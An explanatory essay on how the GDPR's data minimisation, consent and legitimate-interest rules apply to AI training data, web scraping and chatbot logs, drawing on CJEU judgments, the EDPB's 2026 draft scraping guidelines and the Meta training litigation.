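# Data minimisation and consent under the GDPR as a model for regulating privacy in AI systems

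## What the GDPR says about collecting and using personal data

Data minimisation and consent are two central rules of European privacy law. Under data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to the use of their data. Both rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied in every EU country since May 2018. It also binds companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

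Regulators now apply these rules to companies that train AI models on text copied from the web and store what people type into chatbots. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether the rules suit AI. Some would keep them and require companies to ask people before using their data for AI. Others would give AI developers wider permission than they have today, and a third group would replace consent with fixed legal limits that nobody can waive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Court rulings on the GDPR up to that date all interpret the 2016 wording, so this section begins with that wording.

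### Personal data, processing and controllers

Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human, not a company. Personal data includes a name or an identity number, and also a location trace, a cookie number, or a description that fits only one person in a village, because someone could work out who it refers to. The information does not have to be true or secret. A newspaper article about a local councillor contains personal data, and so does a forum post under a nickname that others can trace.

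Whether data identify someone can depend on who holds them. Organisations often pseudonymise their records by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that such records can remain personal data for the organisation that coded them but be anonymous for a recipient who cannot re-identify anyone, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

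Processing means doing practically anything with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining, sharing or deleting it. A company that copies a web page to its server has processed any personal data on that page, even if it never opens the file.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for complying with the GDPR. A dentist with a cabinet of patient files is a controller, and so is an AI company that decides to copy a discussion forum for training. Each EU country has a data protection authority, a regulator that hears complaints and can fine controllers.

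### The principles of Article 5

Article 5 sets out the principles that govern all processing. A controller must act lawfully and fairly and be open with people about what it does. Purpose limitation means that it must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, which is data minimisation. The controller must also keep the data accurate and secure. Under storage limitation, it may hold data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The last principle, accountability, requires the controller to be able to show that it complies with all the others.

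The purpose limitation principle allows some reuse of personal data for new purposes. If a controller has neither consent nor a specific law permitting the reuse, Article 6(4) requires it to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. Reuse for scientific research or statistics, under suitable safeguards, does not count as incompatible.

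Data minimisation ties the permitted amount of data to the purpose, which the controller chooses, rather than setting a fixed limit. A hospital may need a full medical history, while a gym needs bank details and little else. This flexibility lets the rule fit any kind of organisation, but it is also a weakness, because a controller that describes its purpose broadly enough can argue that it needs nearly everything. How far courts accept that argument matters a great deal for AI, where the purpose may be as broad as building a model that can do any task with text.

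The GDPR's principles are older than the web. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices for computerised records. It ruled out secret record systems, gave people the means to see and correct their files, and required consent before an organisation reused data for a new purpose. It put no general cap on how much an organisation could collect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines in 1980 that began with a limit on collection and called for the person's knowledge or consent "where appropriate". *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025) traces the present system to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which turned such principles into binding instructions for national legislatures. The directive required data to be "not excessive" and already listed six legal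 grounds for processing it. The GDPR replaced the directive with a single law that applies directly, and tightened "not excessive" to "limited to what is necessary".

### Six legal grounds, of which consent is one

Many people believe that the GDPR forbids any use of personal data without consent. It does not. Cookie banners probably feed the belief, though most of them exist because of a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, which does require consent for most cookies. Under Article 6 of the GDPR a controller needs at least one of six grounds:

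- Consent: the person has agreed to the use for one or more specific purposes.
- Contract: the controller needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, as a courier needs an address.
- Legal obligation: a law compels the controller to use the data, as when an employer reports wages to the tax office.
- Vital interests: the use protects someone's life, as when a hospital looks up the blood group of an unconscious patient.
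- Public task: the controller is doing official work in the public interest.
- Legitimate interest: the controller or someone else has a lawful interest that needs the data, and the rights of the people concerned do not override it. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks.

The GDPR does not rank the legal grounds for processing personal data, and a controller needs only one. The CJEU does favour consent in one respect, because it interprets the other five grounds narrowly, as exceptions. All five contain the word "necessary", and much of the case law concerns what that word means. A controller that has a legal ground must still comply with Article 5.

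### What counts as consent

Consent under Article 4(11) must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it by a statement or other clear act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove that the person consented. A consent request inside a longer document, such as terms of service, must stand out from the rest and use plain language. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Anything the controller did lawfully before the withdrawal stays lawful. For online services, a parent must consent on behalf of children under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13.

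The requirement that consent be freely given is the hardest to apply. Under Article 7(4), regulators and courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need, but the article does not ban this outright. Facebook is a difficult case because since November 2023 its users in the EU have had to accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription for a version without it.

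Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special category data. These are data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The article prohibits processing these data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interest is not an exception, so a company that relies on it for ordinary data must also meet one of the exceptions if the data reveal, say, an illness.

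The exception for public data is narrow, as Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, established in a case against Meta, Facebook's owner. In February 2019 he mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion in Vienna, which the organisers streamed and later put online. He had never mentioned it on his Facebook profile, but Meta could infer an interest in the subject from the websites he visited. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) accepted that he might well have made his sexual orientation public, but held that this gave Meta no right to process other data about it gathered from partner websites and apps.

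### Legitimate interest and the right to object

Legitimate interest is the most flexible of the six grounds and the one that companies and regulators argue about most. To rely on it, a controller must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data for that interest, and the interest must pass a balancing test against the rights of the people affected.

A dispute over Dutch tennis players' data shows how the steps apply. Anyone who joins a local tennis club in the Netherlands automatically becomes a member of the national association, the KNLTB. In 2018 the association sold members' details to two sponsors without asking them. A sports retailer received names and addresses to post a leaflet of special offers. The country's largest provider of games of chance received birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and club names as well, for a telephone campaign. Some members complained, and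 the Dutch authority fined the association €525,000. The association challenged the fine, and the Amsterdam court referred the legal question to the CJEU, which interprets EU law in such references and leaves the national court to decide the case.

In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the CJEU sided with the association on which interests count, rejecting the Dutch authority's argument that only those recognised in legislation do. The court held that any lawful interest can qualify, even a purely commercial one, and the GDPR's preamble gives direct marketing as an example.

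The association had a weaker case on necessity. A controller fails this step if it could reasonably achieve its goal just as effectively by less intrusive means, and the Court read the requirement together with data minimisation. It observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details passed on.

For the balancing test, the Court told the Amsterdam judges to weigh what members could reasonably expect when they signed up, the scale of the processing and its effect on them. It strongly hinted that the balance would go against the gambling company, which had no relevant relationship with the members and whose calls might expose some of them to addiction.

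The Court's remark about asking first is awkward because legitimate interest exists for cases without consent. If the mere possibility of asking ruled it out, it would rarely apply. The Court did not go that far. An association can write to its members, but the Amsterdam court still had to check whether asking them would serve the association's interest equally well. A company that copies pages written by millions of strangers does not have their addresses. The balancing test would determine whether the company's position is stronger because it cannot ask, or weaker because the strangers do not expect the copying.

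Under Article 21, anyone may object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest or a public task. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute. Because processing continues until someone objects, this opt-out system protects only people who know about the processing. For that reason, a controller that collects data directly from someone must tell them at the time which legitimate interest it is pursuing.

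The right to erasure in Article 17 follows from the same rules. People can have their data deleted when the controller no longer needs the data, when they withdraw consent and no other legal ground applies, when they successfully object to the processing, or when the processing was unlawful. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that deletion would seriously impair. Article 17 has no special provision for trained models.

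### How the Court applies data minimisation

Most of what the data minimisation principle now requires comes from two judgments. In the first, Mousse, a French association that defends LGBT rights, complained that the railway company SNCF Connect made every online customer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected the complaint in 2021. It considered the title necessary for the transport contract and thought that addressing customers by title was customary.

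In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2025), the CJEU held that a railway could not rely on the contract ground to collect customers' titles ("Monsieur" or "Madame") for use in its communications. For that ground to apply, data must be objectively indispensable to the service, and it is not enough that they are useful or mentioned in the contract. A railway has to communicate with its passengers, and may do so politely, but it can use a neutral greeting. The Court noted that SNCF Connect seemed to use such greetings already, and that a customer who selected the wrong title still got the same journey.

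The company's stronger argument was that some night trains have carriages for one gender only, and that staff who assist disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. The Court replied that the company could ask those passengers and had no reason to ask everyone else. This is perhaps the most useful passage in the judgment for other industries, because it shows that needing some people's data does not justify collecting the same data from everyone. The Court also declined to use social custom to judge whether collecting data is necessary. It thought first names and surnames would probably be enough for marketing.

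SNCF Connect also could not rely on customers' right to object. Under the ruling, available in English in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), courts do not consider that right when they assess whether processing is necessary. A company therefore cannot make excessive collection lawful by offering an opt-out afterwards.

Mousse concerned a single field in a form, whereas Schrems's case against Meta, which the Court decided three months earlier, concerned data collection with no evident end. Meta gathers data on what people do on Facebook and, through cookies and code embedded in other websites, on what they do elsewhere. A "like" button sends Meta a record of the visit as soon as the page loads, even if the visitor doesn't click it. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, Schrems had visited sites for a gay audience and sites of political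 parties, and then received matching advertising.

In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a platform may not pool every kind of personal data it obtains, with no time limit, to target advertisements. The Court set no maximum period and left the national court to judge how long Meta could reasonably keep data for advertising, but it held that unlimited storage is disproportionate in any case. According to datenrecht.ch, this is an outright prohibition of the most extensive kind of processing, which leaves no room for balancing.

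noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, concluded in *CJEU* (2024) that the limit holds even for users who agree to personalised advertising. This is the winning side's account, and the operative part of the judgment does not mention consent. But the conclusion follows from the regulation, because Article 5 applies whichever ground a controller has under Article 6. Consent can therefore provide a ground for processing, but it does not remove the controller's duty to minimise data.

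In both cases the judges could imagine the service without the disputed data. Trains can run without passengers ticking a box, and Facebook can show advertisements based on last month's clicks instead of everything since 2004. This test is harder to apply to training a general-purpose model. Developers can argue that they need the whole collection of web pages even though no single page is indispensable, and neither judgment settles whether necessity should be assessed for each page or for the collection as a whole.

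### Where an AI system meets personal data

An AI system can involve personal data in its training set, in the trained model, and in the prompts and logs from its use. Ruschemeier insists on treating the stages of a model's life separately because the legal basis differs between them.

Developers of large language models get most of their training text by web scraping, the automated copying of websites. This text includes people's names, birth dates and life stories. Since the developer has no contact with most of these people, Ruschemeier argues that it cannot rely on consent or contract and that legitimate interest is the only possible legal ground. Her argument holds for indiscriminate scraping, but a company that trains on its own users' posts can ask them for consent.

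Unlike the files it was trained on, a trained model is a large matrix of numbers with no list of names in it. Training can remove the link to individuals, and the GDPR would not apply to a model from which nobody could realistically reconstruct personal data. However, researchers have extracted passages about real people from language models, an effect they call memorisation. If a model retains personal data in this way, storing the model counts as processing, and people's rights to object and to erasure may apply to the model as well as to its training files.

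People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their relatives, and the provider may keep the exchange in an inference log. The provider has a direct relationship with the user and can ask for consent, but it has no such relationship with the relative whose illness the user describes. A chatbot also processes personal data when it produces a statement about a named person, and Ruschemeier notes that it makes no difference whether the statement is correct.

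## How the rules apply to AI training data

The fullest account of how the GDPR applies to web scraping is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted as a draft on 7 July 2026. The national data protection authorities agree common guidance through this board. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the authorities intend to interpret the law. Public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still offered only version 1.0. *Thought for the week* (2026), a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that major structural changes are unlikely but that small, important clarifications are possible.

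The draft covers private companies that scrape websites for generative AI, hire a contractor to do it, or acquire an already scraped dataset. A contractor that follows the developer's documented instructions may count as a processor, which handles data on another's behalf, while the developer remains the controller. A developer that acquires a dataset is responsible for its own use of it, and the original scraper is responsible for the scraping. The Board left out data brokers that scrape and sell data without training models. The American privacy group EPIC objected in its consultation response that brokers often build massive datasets to sell for many purposes, and that if they are left out, nobody would apply the precautions the Board wants taken before scraping starts.

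Scraping can be targeted by criteria such as language, topic or web domain. In untargeted scraping, a crawler follows every link it finds, so a short list of starting addresses can grow to cover a large part of the web. The developer may then not know whose data it holds. The EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how such a developer can meet the accountability principle, but insists that it must. Much of the criticism of the draft starts from this requirement.

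### Why consent drops out

The EDPB writes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping. Like Ruschemeier, the Board reasons that a scraper has no direct relationship with the people on the pages. It adds that the scraper most probably cannot identify them all, and that some of them do not know the data are online. According to the Board, people who post on a public page have not agreed to scraping for a specific purpose. The absence of a robots.txt file, in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, does not count as consent either.

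When developers cannot practically ask people for consent to train on their data, the remaining legal ground is usually legitimate interest. The difficulty of obtaining consent does not by itself make the processing lawful, and a developer that fails any step of the legitimate interest test will usually have no other legal ground.

### Stating an interest and showing a need

The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. This is the easiest step. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted at the Irish authority's request, lists developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud as examples of interests that may qualify.

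Stating a purpose is harder for general-purpose models, because the developer may not yet know what people will use them for. The EDPB recommends that the developer describe the objective instead, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific and whether the model is for internal or outside use. In its 2024 opinion, the Board also told authorities to expect some detail about the model's type and expected functions. A company could meet both expectations by declaring that it is building a commercial general-purpose language model, a purpose broad enough to cover nearly any text.

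Limits on the use of personal data in training therefore depend more on the necessity test. The EDPB said in 2024 that using personal data is not necessary if a model that involves no personal data could serve the purpose. A developer would struggle to show that a tool for tidying up spreadsheets needs personal data, while a chatbot that answers questions about politicians plainly needs some data about them. The amount of data must also be proportionate.

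The CJEU's judgments left open whether a developer must show a need for each page or only for the collection as a whole. The EDPB in effect takes a middle course. It asks developers to decide which kinds of sources and data to collect, and says that narrowing the collection criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial for passing the necessity step. This resembles the Mousse ruling, in which a railway's need to know some passengers' gender did not justify asking all of them. A developer that wants informal conversation in its training set may have a case for scraping public forums, but that would not justify scraping a social network used mainly by children.

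### What data minimisation means for a training set

Data minimisation does not forbid large training sets. It forbids personal data that the model does not need, and the EDPB wants developers to work out what they need before the scraping begins. At that stage a developer should:

- consider using synthetic data, which a computer generates, in place of personal data;
- define precise collection criteria and make an inventory of what it will collect;
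- filter out types of data it does not need, such as bank transactions or location records, where it can separate them;
- leave out websites that by their nature contain data about vulnerable people or other sensitive material;
- leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a similar ai.txt file or a CAPTCHA, a test that only a human should pass.

During collection, the developer should run filters that recognise data by their format. These can find and remove telephone numbers and social security numbers, which follow predictable patterns, but will miss a sentence about a neighbour's divorce. After collection, the developer should, where feasible, anonymise or pseudonymise real data or replace them with synthetic data. The EDPB suggested in 2024 that developers replace real names and email addresses with invented ones, which suits language models because the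 person's identity often doesn't matter to the training.

The need for accuracy is another reason to collect less data. The Board recommends using reliable sources, timestamping each item and spot-checking random samples, all of which become harder as the collection grows.

The Board has tightened its position on robots.txt. In its 2024 opinion, it listed respecting these files among the extra measures that could help a developer pass the balancing test. In its 2026 draft, it says every developer should respect them as part of data minimisation. Only safeguards that go beyond a developer's legal duties count in its favour in the balancing test, so obeying robots.txt should no longer help it pass.

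In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte objects that the Board is turning robots.txt, a rudimentary, 30-year-old web server standard, into a legal barrier that will create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services and so has a stake in the outcome, but part of its complaint is sound. A robots.txt file records what the website's operator wants, and the person who wrote a post on the site has no say over the file, though they may be more or less willing than the operator to have the post scraped.

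### How the balancing test works for scraping

The EDPB weighs the developer's interest against people's wish to control their own data and the risk that those who feel watched will censor themselves. A model, especially one with a search tool, might also help someone identify a person who posted anonymously, or make a fake picture or recording of a person. Using financial records, location data or data about children weighs more heavily against the developer. So does collecting data on a larger scale, since a developer that scrapes more websites interferes with more people's privacy. The EDPB adds that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training, which makes any harm harder to reverse.

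Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect. The Board compares two content-sharing platforms. The first is open to everybody, has no rule against scraping, and warns its users that others may scrape their content, so they can reasonably expect developers to train on what they upload. The second blocks crawlers, uses CAPTCHAs, and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development, so its users cannot reasonably expect such training. Most websites fall between the two and have published no position that an ordinary user would notice. The Board says only that people cannot be assumed to expect scraping in every situation and for every purpose, and that a privacy notice alone does not create that expectation.

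If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards and repeat the test. It might skip content that users can see only after logging in, or online directories where anyone can look up a person's address. It might set a cut-off date, or publish the list of scraped sites. The EDPB's 2024 opinion added a pause between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object, and an unconditional opt-out, for which people need not give the personal reasons that Article 21 requires. Developers could also keep a list of people who do not want their data scraped from particular sites. To join, people must have heard of the developer and must give it the details that identify them on those sites.

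Law firms see these safeguards as the most important practical part of the draft. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) concludes that developers who filter, pseudonymise, publish their scraping lists, offer opt-outs and guard against memorisation are significantly more likely to pass.

In one of the Board's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no extra measures to protect them or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company that builds a text generator may generally rely on it if it uses only freely accessible pages whose content the people concerned have themselves manifestly made public. The company must also exclude copyrighted works whose owners object to data mining, limit memorisation, help people exercise their rights and name its sources.

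The favourable example covers much less than an ordinary web crawl collects. A newspaper profile of a councillor contains the councillor's data, but the newspaper published it rather than the councillor. Court reports, memorial pages and forum threads about absent third parties also contain data that someone else published. A developer that scrapes them may still pass the test, but it cannot rely on this example.

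### Informing people: a closed group and twenty years of public pages

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller obtains data from somewhere other than the person concerned. The controller must then tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it got the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants developers to judge whether the effort is disproportionate by comparing it with the effect on people of never being told. Developers make this comparison for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The EDPB's draft gives two examples, one in which the developer must inform people and one in which it need not.

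A developer might want to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. It collects messages from a closed group of 5,000 people who have discussed a particular topic over the past two years in their own professional or social jargon. The data include full names, email addresses and participant numbers. Because the data are recent, the developer can contact everyone, and sending 5,000 notices is not a great burden, it must inform each member individually.

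In the other case, a developer gathers a very large volume of material from social media pages and discussion forums going back twenty years. The material contains no direct identifiers but may still concern thousands or millions of people. The developer has no link to them and may have no way to reach them. Writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may instead publish the information it owes them on its own website, in clear language and where it is easy to find. It must also take protective measures, such as leaving out pages on which people are directly identifiable.

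These examples settle only the duty to inform, not whether either developer has a legal ground for processing the data. The developer with the closed group may lack one even after sending its 5,000 emails, because members of a closed group have little reason to expect outsiders to train on their messages, and the Board suggests leaving out content behind a login. The developer could also have asked for consent in the same emails. In the tennis case, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have asked its members before selling their details, and that reasoning fits a developer with 5,000 email addresses well.

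Members who receive the email can also object before training starts. People whose posts are among twenty years of public pages receive nothing, and must find the notice on the website of a company they may never have heard of. Collecting more people's data thus lightens the duty to inform. The Board limits this effect by counting scale against the developer in the balancing test and warning companies not to rely on the exception routinely. Still, *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, fairly describes the website notice as addressed to everyone but in practice read by no one.

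### Sensitive data collected by accident

Special category data pose a harder problem, because legitimate interest does not lift Article 9's prohibition on processing them. A crawler that copies millions of pages will almost certainly copy some posts about illnesses, sexual orientation or religious belief, whatever filters the developer uses. Read strictly, the prohibition would make nearly every large scrape unlawful.

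The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the CJEU's judgment of 24 September 2019 on search engines, which also handle pages containing sensitive data without choosing them. The Court refused to exempt search engines from the prohibition on processing such data, but held that it applies to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, an operator must check the links that appear in searches for a person's name when that person asks it to.

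For the Board the same reasoning can be relevant to AI training if a developer meets four conditions, which it must assess case by case:

- The developer's processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- The developer collects special category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the material includes such data, and therefore to keep them out.
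- The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, the developer must set precise criteria and filters before scraping to keep special category data out. Afterwards it must delete any such data that it finds or that a person plausibly reports. While building the model, it must test whether outsiders can extract such data and must filter the output. Once the system is running, it must monitor the answers and act at once if sensitive data appear, for instance by blocking certain prompts. In the longer term, the Board wants developers to consider machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

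The condition about similarity is the weak point, because the Board never says whether training a language model is similar enough to running a search engine and leaves each developer to make that case for itself. Privacy World argues that the two differ in the most important respect. The Court could be flexible because a search engine can verifiably remove a link for one person on request. A developer cannot remove one person from a trained model in that way and can only filter its output.

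This reading of the judgment seems right. The Board's duty to delete data from the training set on request is the closest equivalent to removing a link, but it helps only people who complain before the current or next model is trained. The legislature may provide a clearer rule. The Digital Omnibus would create an explicit legal basis for residual special category data, subject to robust safeguards, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026). It was still a proposal on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position.

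The same law firm noted that the French authority had published guidance on AI agents and the Dutch authority had published guidance on generative AI in the same month as the scraping draft. The firm concluded that regulators want AI developers to follow the GDPR but don't want it to block AI development.

### Training on a company's own users

The 2024 opinion, unlike the 2026 draft, covers companies that train on data they already hold about their own users. Since the GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, a company that could ask its users for consent may still try to rely on legitimate interest. But the EDPB notes that a company's direct relationship with its users matters. The company can tell users about the training beforehand, which may affect what they reasonably expect, and it may have less intrusive methods available that a scraper lacks.

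Asking users for consent would not cover everyone in the data, because someone who posts a photograph of a birthday party cannot consent to training on behalf of the other people in it. But a platform can ask the people who log in every day to opt in, so it needs a better reason for not asking than someone who scrapes the web does.

### Meta's training plans and the Irish regulator

Meta's plan to train its language model on data from adult users in Europe was the first large test of these rules. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads supervision of the company in the EU, about the plan in March 2024 and announced it publicly in June. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven member states, the DPC raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

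In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion already described. The Board delivered it in December, and Meta then presented a revised plan. After the DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made further recommendations, Meta added safeguards, chiefly a right to object and steps to remove identifying details from the training data. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards were effective and appropriate.

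On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that AI training would start on 27 May. It planned to use adults' public content on Facebook and Instagram, including profile pictures, comments, reviews and contributions to public groups, along with their conversations with Meta's AI. Users who did not want this had to object.

Meta let users opt out of AI training, but in 2024 it hid the objection form so deep in its settings that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it, according to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), an essay by a German law academic. Pesch also acknowledges that Meta gave its users more of a say than its rivals did. Users of X, formerly Twitter, mostly learned from a viral post that its owner trained AI on their tweets by default.

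### The Cologne ruling of May 2025

On 12 May 2025, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta's AI training, challenging only the use of public posts. The association argued that Meta had not shown that it needed the data, that the safeguards would have little practical effect and that the training broke the ban on processing special category data. Meta replied that it had no equally suitable, less intrusive method and that it needed European posts to adapt its AI to regional customs.

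The court refused the injunction on 23 May, one day after the hearing. In its judgment, which the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court accepted that Meta would be processing personal data and that the GDPR applies in full alongside the EU's AI Act. Meta had not relied on the compatibility rule in Article 6(4), which the court did not regard as a legal ground in its own right. On a summary examination, the judges held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, the only ground they found that could justify the training. They therefore had to accept, at least provisionally, that Meta needed the posts and that its users' rights did not override its interest.

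The association had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. The argument had some force because Facebook and Instagram posts would go into the same training set. The court reasoned that "combining" means linking data about the same person, as a company does when it builds a profile, whereas Meta would be putting partly de-identified fragments into one unstructured collection. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that the court could not consult the European Commission or refer the point to the CJEU in urgent proceedings.

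Lawyers disagree about how far to rely on the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called it convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) said it offers guidance to every company that wants to train on customer data. PwC Legal cautions that, although the refusal is final, the court assessed the facts and the law only summarily, and a full trial could end differently.

Pesch is scathing about the procedure. The court relied on statements from a Meta manager that did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence, according to two people who attended the hearing, one on the association's side and the other an independent observer. It also gave great weight to a one-page press release that the DPC had issued the night before, which cited no provision of the GDPR. Her objection to the press release doesn't depend on either source. The DPC had decided not to intervene for the time being, which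 is not a finding that the practice was lawful, and it was still waiting for Meta's report.

According to Pesch, the head of Hamburg's data protection authority expressed serious concerns about the training at the hearing and announced an urgent procedure to stop it in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta began training, in favour of a consistent European position. A Dutch foundation then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training, but the judges dismissed the case on 12 August for lack of urgency. Neither German court held a full trial on whether training on user posts satisfies the GDPR.

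### Do the Guidelines ask for the impossible?

Critics of the 2026 draft mainly complain that the Board admits several practical limits but writes its requirements as if they did not exist. Privacy World makes this case in the most detail. The Board wants developers to map their data and filter it by category in advance, though they may not know what they have collected. It lets output filters count in a developer's favour, though nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. It also brings copyright into the balancing test, though civil courts normally decide whether a scraper has infringed copyright. On this view, developers are in practice left with a duty to keep a good record of their efforts.

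The complaint that developers do not know what they have collected is the easiest to answer, because their ignorance is largely the result of choosing to collect without criteria. The Board is asking them to set some. A company that restricts its crawl to certain languages, domains and types of site will still pick up data it did not expect, but far less. Relaxing the duty for the developers who know least would reward untargeted scraping.

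The Board also has a partial answer on copyright. Its text-generator example describes a company that may generally pass the balancing test, but does not imply that every other company must fail. An authority can also check, without deciding who owns the copyright, whether a developer respected published objections to data mining, although Privacy World notes that the EU's AI Office is responsible for this task for general-purpose models.

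The complaint about output filters is much stronger. Safeguards can tip the balancing test because they reduce the harm to people. Some of the Board's measures do this by limiting what a developer collects, since a model cannot leak data that its developer never collected. An output filter makes data harder to see but does not remove them. How much that matters depends on whether a trained model contains personal data at all, which the Board wants authorities to decide case by case. If it does, a developer that passes the test mainly through filters still holds as much personal data as it did before.

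EPIC, by contrast, wants the Board to state more firmly when developers cannot lawfully scrape for AI training, "which is nearly always". If the IAPP commentary is right about the final text, neither side is likely to get the revision it wants. The Board could still easily meet Privacy World's most useful request by stating whether developers can comply by documenting reasonable efforts or must show that they actually reduced the intrusion.

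## How the rules apply to prompts, chat logs and AI agents

Unlike a web scraper, a chatbot provider can ask its users for consent, but it cannot ask the people they write about.

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells ChatGPT that her friend Karim, who teaches at the school on her street, has just learned that he has multiple sclerosis. She asks how the illness usually develops and how she can help him. ChatGPT gives her a useful answer, but OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, now has a record of Karim's name and diagnosis without his knowledge.

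### What the provider stores, and on which legal ground

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (24 August 2026) states that the company collects the user's prompt and any attached files, as well as the IP address, the time of the request, device and browser details, and an approximate location. OpenAI uses this data to answer the prompt, develop its services, train its models, personalise the service, show advertisements on its cheaper plans, detect fraud and misuse, and meet legal duties.

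Each purpose needs its own legal ground, so a company can process the same message on several grounds at once. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user as the ground for answering a message. This fits the CJEU's ruling against the French railway, because OpenAI cannot answer a question without processing it. OpenAI asks users of its Free and Go plans for consent to personalised advertising, which may draw on past chats. It relies on legitimate interest for generic advertisements, which it may still choose based on the user's current chat.

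OpenAI may train its models on chats unless the user opts out. Silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, so this default needs another legal basis, in practice legitimate interest. Legitimate interest also covers looking for misuse, as it does detecting fraud. Where EU or national law requires the company to keep or hand over data, the basis is legal obligation.

### The friend's diagnosis

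None of this works as well for Karim. The woman has done nothing unlawful, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. But this exemption does not cover a company that supplies the means for such activity.

OpenAI cannot rely on its contract with the user to process data about Karim, because that ground applies only when the person whose data is processed is a party to the contract. She also cannot consent on his behalf. That leaves legitimate interest, which does not lift the ban on processing health data. The exceptions for explicit consent and for data a person has made public do not apply, because nobody has asked Karim for his consent and he has not made his illness public.

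A chatbot provider could use the search-engine argument that the EDPB's draft offers to web scrapers who collect sensitive data incidentally. The argument is easier to make for answering than for training, because the provider has to process whatever the user types in order to reply but can choose whether to train on it afterwards. However, the draft covers only scraping and already relies on an analogy with search engines, so the provider would have to extend that analogy to chatbots.

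Karim could also ask for access or erasure, or object, but he is unlikely to do so because he would first have to know about the chat. The provider is unlikely to tell him, because contacting everyone whom users mention would require identifying them all, which would be worse for their privacy than not telling them. Providers therefore publish general notices. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, renamed its notice on model training the "Non-User Privacy Policy". Someone in Karim's position would have no reason to read it unless he guessed that a friend had mentioned him to Claude.

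In practice, his protection depends on how much data the provider keeps and how it uses that data. If his friend opts out of training, that protects him too, though the setting exists for her benefit.

### Retention and training defaults

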